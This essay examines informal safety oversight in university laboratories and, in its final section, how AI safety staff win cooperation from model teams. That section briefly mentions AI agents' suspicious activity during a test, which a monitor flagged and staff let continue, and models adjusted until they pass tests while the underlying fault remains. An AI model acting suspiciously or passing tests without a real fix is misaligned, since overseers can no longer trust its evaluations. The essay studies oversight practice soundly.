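These data cannot show whether tenure affects violations apart from funding, although Basbug and colleagues list tenure among their main findings. Tenured PIs tend to have more funding, and once the model includes it, the plausible effect of tenure ranges from nearly six fewer violations to four more.

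The evidence for funding is stronger, but the effect is small over most of the funding range. The best test compares a laboratory with itself in richer and poorer years, which removes fixed differences between laboratories, such as an awkward building. That result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though Basbug and colleagues call their hypothesis confirmed. The figure of 5.6 for the top 5% is striking because it nearly equals a whole year's average. But few laboratories can have moved from the bottom half to the top 5% within five years, so the estimate depends heavily on smaller moves in between.

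Arrogance is only one possible reason for the link with money. A rich laboratory may have more bottles, machines and waste for an inspector to fault. Controlling for headcount and publications deals with some of this, but neither measures the quantity of chemicals. Funding can also grow faster than floor space, which leads to crowding and blocked corridors. A PI with a large group may be too busy or too often away to supervise it, even if he respects the safety office. Inspectors could also look harder at laboratories with a bad reputation. Or they could go easier on famous ones, which would hide part of the effect.

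A laboratory can have violations at every inspection without ignoring the inspectors, since it could fix all seven problems from one visit and have seven new ones at the next. To measure how PIs respond, researchers could take problems that a laboratory can fix itself within a week, such as unlabelled bottles, and count how many remain at a follow-up visit. If the best-funded PIs left more of these unfixed, that would be much better evidence that they were ignoring the inspectors than a count of violations.

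### Deny, dispute, delegate

The interviews give more direct evidence of PIs ignoring inspectors, though only from the safety staff's side. Basbug and colleagues sort the PIs' responses into three kinds. Some deny that the rules have anything to do with safety in their lab. Others accept the rules but dispute the finding, for example by saying an experiment does not require a lab coat. The rest delegate the problem to a student or manager and take no further interest. One professor with a prestigious chair left everything to a lab manager, who put safety training at the bottom of his list and said, "It's not going to happen."

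Staff usually reminded the PI and explained the reasons, then threatened to involve the department head or the EPA. Sometimes they fixed the problem themselves. When one department head kept skipping his online training, a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. The department head complained about the procedures as they went, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. This was a good use of the coordinator's time, but no coordinator would have enough time to do it for fifty stubborn professors.

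The worst laboratory one coordinator oversaw had the same safety findings for several years. The coordinator would go through the needed repairs with the safety representative, then return weeks later to find nothing done. When the department's EHS committee stepped in, the PI told them he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". After that he began asking questions, and the coordinator's explanations had some effect, though the laboratory still needed prodding. So a committee of peers can work, at least when it is willing to act. The explanations seem to have helped only after the committee gave the PI a reason to listen.

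Another coordinator described three letters to a professor whose laboratory had failed two or three inspections in a row. The third letter threatened to close the laboratory and said the university would have to tell any federal funders. Whenever a case got that far, the professor complied. Yet Basbug and colleagues searched the records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

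The threat may have worked so well that nobody needed to carry it out. But a PI who learned that nobody had might think the university was bluffing. Telling the funders is probably the more convincing part, because the laboratory depends on their money.

### Which rules scientists make their own

Scientists sometimes break rules for reasons other than defiance. For *Co-opting regulation*, Joelle Evans spent about two and a half days a week in a 41-member laboratory that studied blood diseases and cancer. She and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices from 230 events, and asked what the scientists thought each practice protected: people's bodies, the environment, the experiment or trust between colleagues.

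When the scientists saw a threat to all four, as they did for 15 of the 33 practices, they expected everybody to comply. Some of these practices came from the law and some from the laboratory's own rules. A postdoctoral fellow once found a radioactive spill in an oven he shared with colleagues, and nobody had signed the radiation log. He emailed the whole laboratory, demanding that the person responsible come forward. People began wearing their radiation badges even when they weren't working with radiation. The culprit eventually owned up, got a lecture from the senior scientist and repeated the training. These scientists used the log to check on one another, so no safety officer had to persuade them that it mattered.

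The scientists treated six other practices as matters of judgement, including wearing lab coats. Experienced researchers put on a coat only for work they considered dangerous, so colleagues who saw one knew to keep away. Someone who wore a coat all the time looked like a beginner, and colleagues joked that "laboratory coats are for when you are cold". No detailed regulation covered nine practices, such as keeping toxic vapour from escaping while opening dozens of tubes, and the scientists relied on their own techniques.

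The last three practices were mostly for show. Fire rules required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, and the senior scientist kept a ruler marked at that length. He toured the laboratory with it before inspections, and the clutter gradually came back afterwards.

Evans and Silbey argue that scientists follow a rule reliably when it also protects their work and their trust in one another. The argument is persuasive but partly circular, because they classified threats by what the scientists recognised, and scientists who take a rule seriously will mention more reasons for it. An officer can still use the idea. A researcher who ignores a warning about her own health may listen if the officer explains that the same precaution keeps bacteria out of her cell cultures.

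The example of the lab coats also shows how relying on scientific judgement can become dangerous. The senior scientist did make newcomers wear coats in the room where they grew cells, but other people's jokes discouraged them from doing so. Sangji had been in Harran's laboratory for less than three months. There is no evidence that anyone there mocked coats, but a custom of relying on experience to decide when to wear protective clothing is hardest on newcomers. An officer who finds a laboratory ignoring a rule can ask to see what people do instead. If that practice requires skills that a new student lacks, the officer should insist on the rule.

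### Why biologists and chemists wanted different officers

Entire departments may also disagree about who should enforce the rules. In *Why do laws need to be practical?*, Silbey (2019) compared the biology and chemistry departments at Eastern, which occupied adjoining buildings and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. She had expected responses to vary with a laboratory's hazards, organisation and past record, but found that they varied by discipline.

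The biologists saw safety rules as an outside burden on research, and one of them asked why they couldn't just refuse. Once the university offered to pay for coordinators, the biologists wanted a coordinator who answered to the central administration. They asked how someone on the department's own staff could tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dirty.

The chemists insisted on somebody from inside the department. They had regulated themselves since 1990, with a professor and a graduate student inspecting every group unannounced twice a year. They thought the central staff knew too little chemistry to recognise unusual hazards, and for about six months they refused even to use the university's inspection form.

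The university gave each department its own coordinator and a partner in the central office. In biology, the new coordinator was handling crises by her second month. In chemistry, the first coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy with the lack of authority, and it took several more changes to find someone the department accepted.

Silbey attributes the difference partly to history. Chemists have worked with fumes and fire for centuries, whereas modern molecular biology dates from the 1970s. Chemistry students go on to jobs in an industry with strict safety practices. Biology laboratories have permanent managers and technicians who can take over safety work, while chemistry laboratories at Eastern had almost none. Chemists' research is also about studying and controlling reactions, which biologists mostly use as tools.

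The two departments' safety records may explain much of this more simply. The chemists had a safety system that worked and wanted to protect it. The biologists had a patchy record, including some of the most flagrant violations in the EPA's inspection, and knew that their own leaders had failed to fix it. Silbey compares only two departments, so she cannot separate the effect of their safety records from the effects of history and laboratory work, and she notes that neither department was unanimous. The UCLA fire happened in a chemistry laboratory, so an officer should not assume that a chemist will treat safety as part of chemistry.

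Other universities can still learn from the biologists' request. They recognised that someone inside the department would struggle to confront its senior members, so they asked in advance for an outsider who could.

### When to stop persuading

Before deciding that a PI is ignoring the safety office, an officer should check who can fix the problem. If the lab is waiting for the facilities department to repair a broken eyewash station, a warning letter to the PI will only cause resentment. It makes more sense to press the facilities department and stop any work that needs the eyewash until it is fixed.

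For problems the laboratory can fix itself, one missed deadline may just mean a busy month. It is more worrying if the officer has explained the reason to the PI in person, agreed a date, and come back to find nothing changed. Persuasion has also probably failed if the PI understands the finding but still says it has nothing to do with safety, or keeps handing it to someone without the time or authority to fix it. Another friendly visit is unlikely to help unless something else has changed.

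The officer should stop the most dangerous work the same day and discuss it afterwards, for example when somebody without protective clothing is handling a liquid that catches fire in air. Missing signs can stay on the ordinary list. A scientist who receives 31 findings in one report can easily treat them all as paperwork, so the officer should separate the few that could kill someone and give them their own deadline.

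A sequence of letters can be too slow even when it works. If UCLA had sent the first letter on 5 November and allowed the laboratory three weeks for each, the third would have gone out on 17 December, and its three weeks would not have ended before the fire 12 days later. The officer therefore needs written authority to halt a single activity at once, without waiting for a committee. As a chemistry professor at Eastern said, "If it is serious you don't want a committee." The committee can review the decision within days, which gives the PI some protection if the officer is wrong.

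For slower cases, the university needs to set its rules before anybody has a particular professor in mind. Every serious finding should have a date for a return visit and a named person to make it. Officers can leave a first minor lapse unrecorded, which preserves much of the benefit of private correction, but should write down the second so that colleagues can see a pattern. Somebody outside the department must have the power to withhold something the PI needs, such as a licence, purchasing rights or access to funds. That person must also be willing to use this power on a professor who brings in a lot of money, because that is when a department head is most likely to give up.

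Stopping work too readily would damage the relationships that safety officers depend on the rest of the time. C&EN, the American Chemical Society's news magazine, reported that after Sangji's death, researchers warned against an adversarial relationship with safety officials. Stopping one procedure does less damage than closing a laboratory, particularly if the officer tells the PI exactly what has to change and comes back the same afternoon to let the work restart.

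## Judging whether informal oversight keeps people safe

A safety officer may record few findings because they correct problems privately or because they have stopped correcting them. A manager, auditor or regulator who sees only the records cannot tell which. Scientists may like both kinds of officer equally, and a few years without a serious accident would not settle the question either.

### What Eastern's clean record left out

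Huising and Silbey report that Eastern had a clean record before the 1999 inspection, but that record must have left out some spills. Huising later watched health physicists clean up minor ones, and such spills were unlikely to be new. The record presumably covered only releases large enough for people outside the laboratory to hear about.

It is also unclear from the record which group of specialists kept people safer. Neither the health physicists nor the biosafety officers had any recorded problems, although the health physicists visited far more often. The extra visits may have done nothing for safety, or serious accidents may have been too rare, and minor ones too poorly recorded, for a difference to appear. Biological accidents are easier to miss, because an infection caught at work can be mistaken for one caught at home, while a Geiger counter will usually find a spilled isotope.

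The health physicists had better evidence than accident counts. Their wipe samples showed contamination, and researchers' film badges measured their radiation dose. A manager could compare these results between laboratories and from year to year. Huising does not report the results, but in complaints she recorded, researchers asked why they never received reports on their badge readings. They also asked how to report a spill, and researchers who didn't know how probably reported few.

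### Why injury counts say little about one officer

Serious injuries matter most, but they are too rare to judge one officer by. Suppose an officer's laboratories average one serious injury every ten years. The chance of going three years without one is about 74%. If the officer lets standards slip until the risk doubles, the chance is still about 55%.

Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents go unreported. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reported 120 accidents in academic research laboratories between 2001 and 2018, or about seven a year nationwide. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, notes that this could mean either that accidents are rare or that people fail to report them.

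An international survey described in Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* makes under-reporting look more likely. Of roughly 2,400 scientists, 86% thought their laboratories were safe places to work, yet just under half, over a thousand people, had been injured. Many also mentioned unreported injuries. The survey is more than a decade old and counted injuries as small as animal bites, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the national count. Still, they make it hard to believe that seven accidents a year is close to the full total. Accidents with pathogens may be no better documented. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) argues that the international community has comparatively neglected accidental breaches of containment.

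Students have particular reasons to keep quiet. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on safety in academic chemistry, says that the difference in power between a PI and a graduate student can discourage students from reporting incidents and near misses. The PI often controls the student's funding and progress towards a degree. One student used the phrase "time is thesis" to explain the pressure to keep working.

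A university that encourages reporting will therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) lists an undergraduate who splashed sodium hydroxide on a shoulder, another who cut a thumb with a clean pipe cutter, and an employee who tripped and bruised a knee. A university that records injuries as minor as a bruised knee is more likely to hear about serious accidents too. If reports of near misses rise while injuries needing hospital treatment stay level, people have probably become more willing to report. If both rise, the laboratories may be becoming less safe.

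The National Research Council calls injury counts "lagging indicators" because they record harm that has already happened. It recommends also tracking "leading indicators", such as near misses, the results of surprise inspections and completed safety analyses, and suggests that tying these to promotion and pay could change people's behaviour. Tying promotion to near misses is risky, because a professor who is rewarded for having few will discourage students from reporting them, and one who is rewarded for having many can easily report trivial ones. The results of surprise inspections are a better basis for promotion because the professor does not control what the inspector records.

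### What complaints and inspection findings can show

Complaints can help a manager find a confusing rule or an unhelpful officer. But a lack of complaints to managers, which Eastern's health physicists achieved, could also mean that an officer asks nothing of anyone.

Inspection findings describe what one inspector noticed on one day and chose to write down. If the number of findings falls, the laboratories may have improved, or the inspector may have become more lenient. People also tidy up before announced inspections. The National Research Council considers unannounced inspections essential, and thinks they can improve relations if inspectors conduct them collegially.

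Repeat findings are more useful because they show whether a correction lasted, but they depend on someone having recorded the problem the first time. Eastern kept safety representatives' weekly checks out of its database. A representative could therefore notice the same unlabelled bottle about 25 weeks in a row between official inspections, and inspectors would still record it as a first finding at the next one.

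Universities also count signatures and completed courses. Eastern's safety staff went from office to office asking professors to sign a statement that they had read the list of their responsibilities. Yet Huising and Silbey report that surveys of faculty, students and staff repeatedly found wide variation in familiarity with the safety system. An auditor could learn more by asking a PI to describe the laboratory's most dangerous procedure and say who checks that people do it properly, then asking a student the same questions.

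### Eastern's practice audit and final audit

The EPA lifted Eastern's consent decree because it was satisfied that the university could detect failures and respond to them. Auditors found full compliance, in the sense that Eastern had a well-designed system, but they also found that many faculty members and some administrators did not know the system well. Huising and Silbey explain that this finding mattered less because the system could identify the poorly informed professors and respond. That is a fair reason to approve a system, provided somebody does respond. The auditors could have tested this by questioning the same professors again a year later.

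The auditors' sample of interviewees was also less reliable than it looked. The safety staff put the "bad actors" into the practice audit partly to find out how badly they would perform, which was sensible, but also in the hope of keeping those people out of the real sample.

For example, if five of 100 professors are bad actors, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about a two in three chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to zero if the staff can keep those five off the list. The auditor can prevent this by drawing names from the full list and refusing to exclude anyone who took part in a practice run.

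Eastern's head of radiation protection hoped for a good audit result, "but not so good" that long-term change would stop. He said some colleagues also wanted to avoid too good a result, to protect their resources, because a poor one would bring in more money. People who prepare an audit may therefore have reasons to make conditions look worse as well as better.

In their 2021 paper on accountability infrastructures, Huising and Silbey explain that auditors of management systems like Eastern's mostly assess whether an organisation has procedures for keeping its equipment working, and spend less time testing the equipment. Auditors need to know how the work is done to do this well. Huising and Silbey also cite Toffel and Short's finding that companies which audited themselves had fewer violations when outsiders later inspected them. This is encouraging, although careful companies may be more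 likely to audit themselves.

### Why outsiders want one stable account

Huising and Silbey use the term "accountability infrastructure" for the network of offices, roles, programmes and procedures that an organisation uses to keep its work in line with outside rules and to explain how it does so. They reviewed the research on compliance inside organisations, looking for three habits: talking problems through, adapting to local conditions, and experimenting with different solutions. They found plenty of talking, less open acknowledgement of local differences, and almost no deliberate comparison of different ways of complying.

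They trace this to a mismatch between what regulators expect and what people inside a university expect. Regulators increasingly let each organisation design its own way of meeting a standard, so they expect two universities to differ. Managers and auditors within a university, though, tend to expect every department to do the same thing. A single, stable account of how the university handles safety is easier to give and to check. When two laboratories follow different practices, an outsider may suspect that one is failing or getting special treatment. If the safety office describes a process of trial and error, it may sound as though it doesn't know what it is doing.

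This gives officers a reason to hide good work. Suppose a coordinator at Eastern let one laboratory pour acid down a sink because a working tank neutralised it, but made the laboratory next door bottle its acid. The coordinator would be right, but the difference could look like favouritism. The coordinator could most easily avoid an argument by reporting that everyone follows the standard rule. The auditor then couldn't tell this exception from one granted because a professor was difficult.

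An auditor can make honesty easier by accepting differences and asking for the reason behind each one. Somebody can check "This sink drains into a tank" against the building plans, but "They're careful people" is much harder to check. The auditor can also ask what would end the exception, such as removing the tank.

A university could run a simple experiment by trying two kinds of waste label in similar laboratories for three months and counting the mistakes. Huising and Silbey suspect that managers rarely allow such experiments because they take spare time and conflict with the idea of one best practice. They also observe that centralised systems usually respond to bad performers by adding rules for everybody, which burdens the good laboratories and rarely changes the bad ones.

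Frank discussion can also become a show. The paper describes industrial workers who doubted that their plant's figures for slips and falls gave an accurate picture, so they drew up an "ugly list" of their own missteps. In safety meetings run by management, workers and managers came to use such accounts to display their shared commitment, which made the plant look more accountable than it was. An auditor who is shown such a list should pick a few items and check whether anyone fixed them.

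### Signs that discretion has become tolerance

Informal oversight can fail because nobody writes anything down. An officer who corrects problems privately should still be able to name the laboratories where he did so last month, describe the problems, and say which he has gone back to check. If he can't, a manager should doubt that he is correcting much. It is also a bad sign when staff avoid writing things down on purpose. Eastern's head of radiation protection told colleagues about the scientist who was caught because he had mentioned a deliberate violation in an email, then joked that people shouldn't put things in email.

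Missing records also distort the precedents that officers rely on. Huising and Silbey point out that in Eastern's "common law" of past cases, as in the courts, only contested cases would enter the formal record, while routine exceptions went unnoticed. A department could have a precedent for dismissing a scientist but lack one for a routine problem such as an unlabelled bottle.

Unequal treatment is another danger. David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that he learned from his graduate course that tenured professors often got more leniency than other staff. A manager can check for this by comparing how long different laboratories got to fix the same common problem, such as unsecured gas cylinders. If junior professors got a week and a famous one got a year, the officer should have a reason related to the hazard.

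Officers may also come to identify with the scientists. Eastern's biosafety officers wanted to be the researchers' peers but still annoyed them with their rules, so wanting to be liked does not always make an officer lenient. More worrying signs are that an officer excuses a hazard by citing the scientist's deadline or reputation, or cannot recall a recent decision that a favoured laboratory disliked. Having a colleague join some visits is a better compromise than moving officers to new laboratories every year, which would weaken such attachments but also lose what the officers had learned. Gillum's course also taught him to use the university's biosafety committee, so that an unwelcome decision did not seem to come from one person.

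The last danger is that an officer's knowledge is lost when the officer leaves. Gillum cites a survey suggesting that six times as many biosafety officers are over 70 as are under 30. This is partly because the field has no standard route in and many people join it from other careers, so it doesn't prove that retirements will soon make laboratories unsafe. But the United States has only a few thousand biosafety professionals, and *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* describes biosafety practice there as highly dependent on each institution's resources and expertise. A university with one experienced officer could lose most of its biosafety expertise when that officer retires.

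Gillum's career shows what a successor might lack. At the University of New Hampshire, he knew the building's plumbing well enough to shut off the steam quickly when a pipe burst in the ceiling. A review committee he managed learned only by questioning a researcher that the forms had left out part of a project on plague. A new officer with only the forms might not have known what to ask.

A simple test is to have a colleague take over an officer's rounds for two weeks while the officer is still employed. Anything the colleague has to phone the officer about is knowledge the office would lose if the officer left. The officer may not want to cooperate. Gillum reports that some biosafety officers refuse to share information even with others in the profession, often because they fear looking incompetent or being fired if their organisation gets bad publicity.

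### An invented example: Alder and Birch

In this made-up example, Alder and Birch are safety officers at the same university. Each oversees 50 laboratories with similar hazards. In one year, Alder recorded 20 findings and Birch recorded 120. Scientists complained about Birch more often, and neither officer's laboratories had a serious injury. Based on this, their manager thinks Alder is better at the job.

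The university then sends an independent inspector, without warning, to 20 laboratories chosen at random from each officer's 50. The inspector checks the same ten things in each, such as whether waste bottles have labels and whether people handling flammable liquids are wearing lab coats. This makes 200 checks per officer. On the day of each visit, before sharing the results, the inspector asks the officer to list any unresolved problems in that laboratory.

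| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the officer recorded in the year | 20 | 120 |
| Failures in 200 random checks | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |
| Estimated failures across all 50 laboratories | 100 | 40 |
| Failures found that could cause serious injury | 12 | 3 |
| Failures the officer already knew about | 30 | 12 |
| Known failures with an agreed date for fixing them | 3 | 11 |

Alder's laboratories have a failure rate 12 percentage points higher than Birch's. If each check were independent, the plausible range for the true difference would be about 5 to 19 points. Failures tend to cluster in the same laboratories, so the real range is wider, but Alder's laboratories are probably worse.

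The last two rows help explain why. Alder knew about 30 of the 40 failures but had agreed a date for fixing only three of them, so he is mostly tolerating problems he has noticed. If he had known about only four, the main problem would be that he didn't know his laboratories, and he might just need to visit more often. If the inspector had found failures in only 5% of the checks, Alder's short list of findings would look like the result of skilful private correction, and Birch might have something to learn from him. His 20 recorded findings are consistent with all three explanations.

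The manager should still be careful about blaming Alder, who may have inherited worse laboratories. Repeating the checks a year later would show whether those laboratories were improving. At an hour each, the 40 visits would take about one working week, which is worth spending to avoid promoting the wrong officer.

### What to record without discouraging honesty

Researchers will admit fewer mistakes if each admission goes into a file under their name. But a safety office needs to spot repeated problems, and new officers need to know what their predecessors knew. The office can meet most of these needs by recording more detail about hazards than about the people involved.

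Boston University's incident log is a good model. It gives the date, the place, what happened, the cause, how to prevent a recurrence and the person's role, but not their name. The remedy was to improve the flow of people through the area where chemicals are dispensed after the sodium hydroxide splash, and to hold the tube with a clamp instead of a hand after the cut thumb. Anyone who uses the same equipment can learn from these entries.

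The log is not fully anonymous, since colleagues could probably work out which undergraduate cut a thumb in a particular building on 23 June. For a small laboratory, it would be safer to publish the month without the day. A log also does not guarantee useful remedies. The employee who tripped was retrained to work more slowly, which may not prevent many falls.

When an officer corrects a first minor lapse on the spot, they need only add it to a running total for that kind of problem, without naming the laboratory. If officers find 12 needles in ordinary bins in a month, the training or the rule is probably at fault. A second lapse goes on the laboratory's own record. Officers should always record exposures and serious hazards in full, because an exposed person may need medical care later and the next officer needs to know where the danger is.

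The university should also promise not to punish people for mistakes they report themselves. The National Research Council compares this to student drinking, where someone who gets help for a friend should not get into trouble for it. The promise should not cover deliberate violations or attempts to hide an injury.

Each local exception needs a written entry with the reason, the officer's name and the circumstances in which it ends. Somebody other than the officer should read a few of these entries every quarter and visit the laboratories concerned. Huising and Silbey cite research by Alexandra Kalev, who found that managers were more likely to meet compliance goals when they had to explain their decisions and knew that the organisation's lawyers would review them. Safety officers may well respond in the same way. A reviewer who reads only the exceptions does not need to know what a researcher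 told the officer in confidence, for example about a misplaced needle.

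## How AI safety staff can gain cooperation without formal power

AI safety staff need help from engineers who have their own deadlines and often report to someone else, so the methods of Eastern's health physicists look worth copying. But a brief search of the literature found no ethnography of safety staff at a leading AI developer. Without one, it is hard to say how these staff spend their days or why engineers listen to them.

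AI safety research rarely studies people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covered 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, and only about 1% of them studied people.

The closest evidence is about responsible AI staff, who work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar problems in AI products. Like AI safety staff, they try to get product teams to make changes before a launch. But the findings may not hold for AI safety staff, because an engineer may react differently to a warning that a model could help with a cyberattack than to a warning that it treats some users unfairly.

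### What studies of responsible AI staff found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from practitioners describing their own work. Interviews can miss tasks people consider too dull to mention, such as collecting waste.

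In the earlier studies, responsible AI work usually fell to individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and regular procedures. But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff complained of too little time for proper tests, and many papers link understaffing to burnout.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail how such staff win people over. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

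Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to establish new practices by persuasion, with little authority from the company. The idea builds on work by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, who argued in 2019 that ethics work clashed with technology companies' faith in technical fixes, individual merit and the market.

Some of the ethics entrepreneurs' tactics resembled those used at Eastern. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to learn who had the most influence on a team. He then worked out with its manager who needed to attend when he presented his results. Kate learned the engineers' jargon and rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", telling teams instead, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Ayesha said she had to message engineers for help, but not too often.

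Some colleagues of the ethics staff were curious and helpful, while others acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on uninterested teams and spent their time with the willing ones. This is understandable, but the least cooperative team may be building the most dangerous model. Eastern's health physicists, by contrast, visited every laboratory that used radioactive material, whether or not the researchers wanted them there.

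The work was also hard on the people who did it. Teams often consulted them just before a launch, when any change was expensive. Frequent reorganisations broke up relationships that had taken a long time to build, and one intern's team had three bosses in three months. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to have to tell a team to stop a launch, with no protection if he did. Many interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds felt this kind of pressure more.

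Testers of AI systems in China reported similar problems. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. They worked at technology companies, outsourcing firms and universities, and on government projects. Eleven said that testing usually began only after developers had built the software. During one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

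Red teams were also small and often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at harmful material. Ren and colleagues cite Rakova and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that responsible AI policies need an organisational structure that fits people's daily work. These interviews illustrate what happens without one, though they cannot show how common such pressure is at American developers.

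The study of responsible AI (RAI) in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) came closer to ethnography. Researchers shadowed governance and project meetings at a technology organisation. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them was the more pressing problem. The researchers observed only meetings and working sessions, supplemented by seven interviews and informal conversations. Even so, their finding fits what happened at Eastern, where the manuals had little effect until somebody worked out how to apply them.

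### Getting regular contact with model teams

A health physicist collecting waste could see whether anyone had left isotopes unlocked. AI safety staff who sit with a model team would mostly see screens, so they would also need to read the team's code changes, training logs and chat channels to learn as much.

The staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when a team consulted them during a product's design, but many teams waited until they had already trained the model. Safety staff who sit near the engineers or eat lunch with them would plausibly hear about plans sooner, although Ali and colleagues did not test this.

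Working closely with developers can make testers less imaginative. A red-teaming researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs based on that knowledge. A safety team could have one person sit with the engineers and have someone who doesn't sit with them test the model.

Engineers can also spend time with the safety team. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which develops Claude, temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Anthropic did this to strengthen its defences and does not say whether it affected cooperation. But when the engineers went back, the staff they had worked with presumably had contacts on more product teams.

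Maintaining evaluation tools, the software a company uses to test its models, is probably closer to the health physicists' scut work. It is dull but necessary, and it gives every team that uses the tools a reason to talk to whoever maintains them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites evidence that practitioners often build their own internal tools, rarely share them, and test for safety in a fairly ad hoc way. Somebody who kept these tools running would learn which tests each team skips and which it runs only before a deadline.

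Engineers may judge a safety researcher who maintains tests by how quickly the tests run. This could lead the researcher to spend all week making a test faster without ever asking whether it detects anything important.

Safety staff would learn what is going wrong across the company by sorting incident reports. But this work requires judgement, so it is not scut work in Huising's sense. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its AI agents during a test, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

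A company that treats sorting as a chore for its newest employee is likely to repeat such mistakes. A reviewer who knows the engineers could find out more quickly what an alert means, but could also accept a friend's assurance that nothing is wrong too readily. A colleague who doesn't know the team should reread a sample of the dismissed reports.

### Doing engineers a favour

AI safety staff could gain cooperation by fixing a team's broken data pipeline or taking over the paperwork for a model's release, though the evidence that such help works is weaker than it looks. Deng and colleagues list four ways to persuade teams or managers to support responsible AI work: reducing the effort it takes, and appealing to long-term profit and reputation, to customer demand, or to regulation. Some of the staff in Ali and colleagues' study made their automated tools as easy to use as possible so that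 more teams would adopt them.

These examples suggest that people do more safety work when it is easier. They don't show that an engineer who owes the safety team a favour will later accept a delay. Huising saw researchers return favours at Eastern, where some health physicists had worked for decades. At a company that reorganises every few months, an engineer may change teams before getting a chance to return a favour.

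Fixing a team's pipeline is probably a better favour than writing its release documents, because whoever fixes it learns how the team handles its data. Safety staff who write the documents can end up vouching for tests they did not run, while the engineers stop thinking about their contents.

Safety staff can attach a condition to a favour, as the health physicist did when he moved the biology department's laboratories. A safety researcher could offer to draft the release documents if the team stops changing the model two days before the final tests. The tests would then apply to the model the company releases.

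The biggest risk is that the safety team spends most of its time handling requests and little of it looking for danger. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams saw ethics work as somebody else's problem and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to do it.

Suppose five safety staff support 20 model teams and have 200 working hours a week between them. If they spend two hours a week with each team and another six on its paperwork, they have 40 hours left for their own investigations. If the company adds five more teams, the same services will take all 200 hours and leave no time for investigations, even though the staff may be more popular than ever and managers who count completed requests will see the highest total yet.

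AI safety teams may have little time to spare. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work, but it suggests that staff should be careful about what they offer to do for everyone.

AI safety staff could ask for more people before taking on a permanent task, as Eastern's health physicists did with biological sharps. They could also reserve a fixed number of hours each week for investigations that nobody has requested, and turn down paperwork that would take up those hours.

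### Raising a problem before it enters a report

Suppose a safety researcher notices that an engineer has tested an old version of a model by mistake. The researcher could write this up as a finding, or could send the engineer a message and have the correct results by the afternoon. The private message is quicker and spares the engineer some embarrassment.

Studies of responsible AI staff offer only indirect support for this approach. Ali and colleagues found that product teams often became defensive when someone raised concerns, and that Dave thought carefully about who should hear his results. Neither they nor Ren and colleagues compare private corrections with formal ones.

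Private correction should work best for problems that one person can fix. An engineer, for example, can rerun a test as a favour but probably can't postpone a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that product managers working with generative AI could take small steps by themselves, such as protecting sensitive data, but audits and red teaming usually needed approval from higher up and support from several teams.

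The comparison with laboratories is weaker when the problem is something the model did. Once a researcher moves a loose needle into a proper container, it is no longer dangerous. But an engineer who adjusts a model until it passes a test it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. If the report omits the original failure, whoever approves the release won't know to look for that problem.

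Safety staff could therefore correct set-up mistakes, such as a missing log or the wrong model version, in private, but always report dangerous behaviour by the model, even if the engineer fixes it the same day. They should still keep a running count of the set-up mistakes, as a safety office would count misplaced needles.

Private conversations also give others a chance to pressure safety staff. The boss who wanted the defending team to win gave a hint, and Ren and colleagues know about it only because a tester told them. A tester who writes down the result before discussing it with the team is harder to talk out of it.

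### Turning a company policy into a test

The case for copying Eastern's coordinators is stronger, because many studies describe the problem the coordinators solved. When the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked for a target. They asked one staff member, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. Eastern's scientists had much the same conversation with the coordinators about how much of a corridor to keep clear.

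Deng and colleagues found more than 100 papers in which practitioners complained that policies, guidelines and tools were too general to use in their own work. In a 2024 study they describe, data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist and built them into their existing procedures. Deng and colleagues also found 19 papers that proposed tools for a particular product, field or stage of development. Many of the tools were designed with their intended users.

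These studies are good evidence that teams want specific instructions and will help write them. They are weaker evidence that the products became safer, because most asked practitioners what they thought of a tool or procedure.

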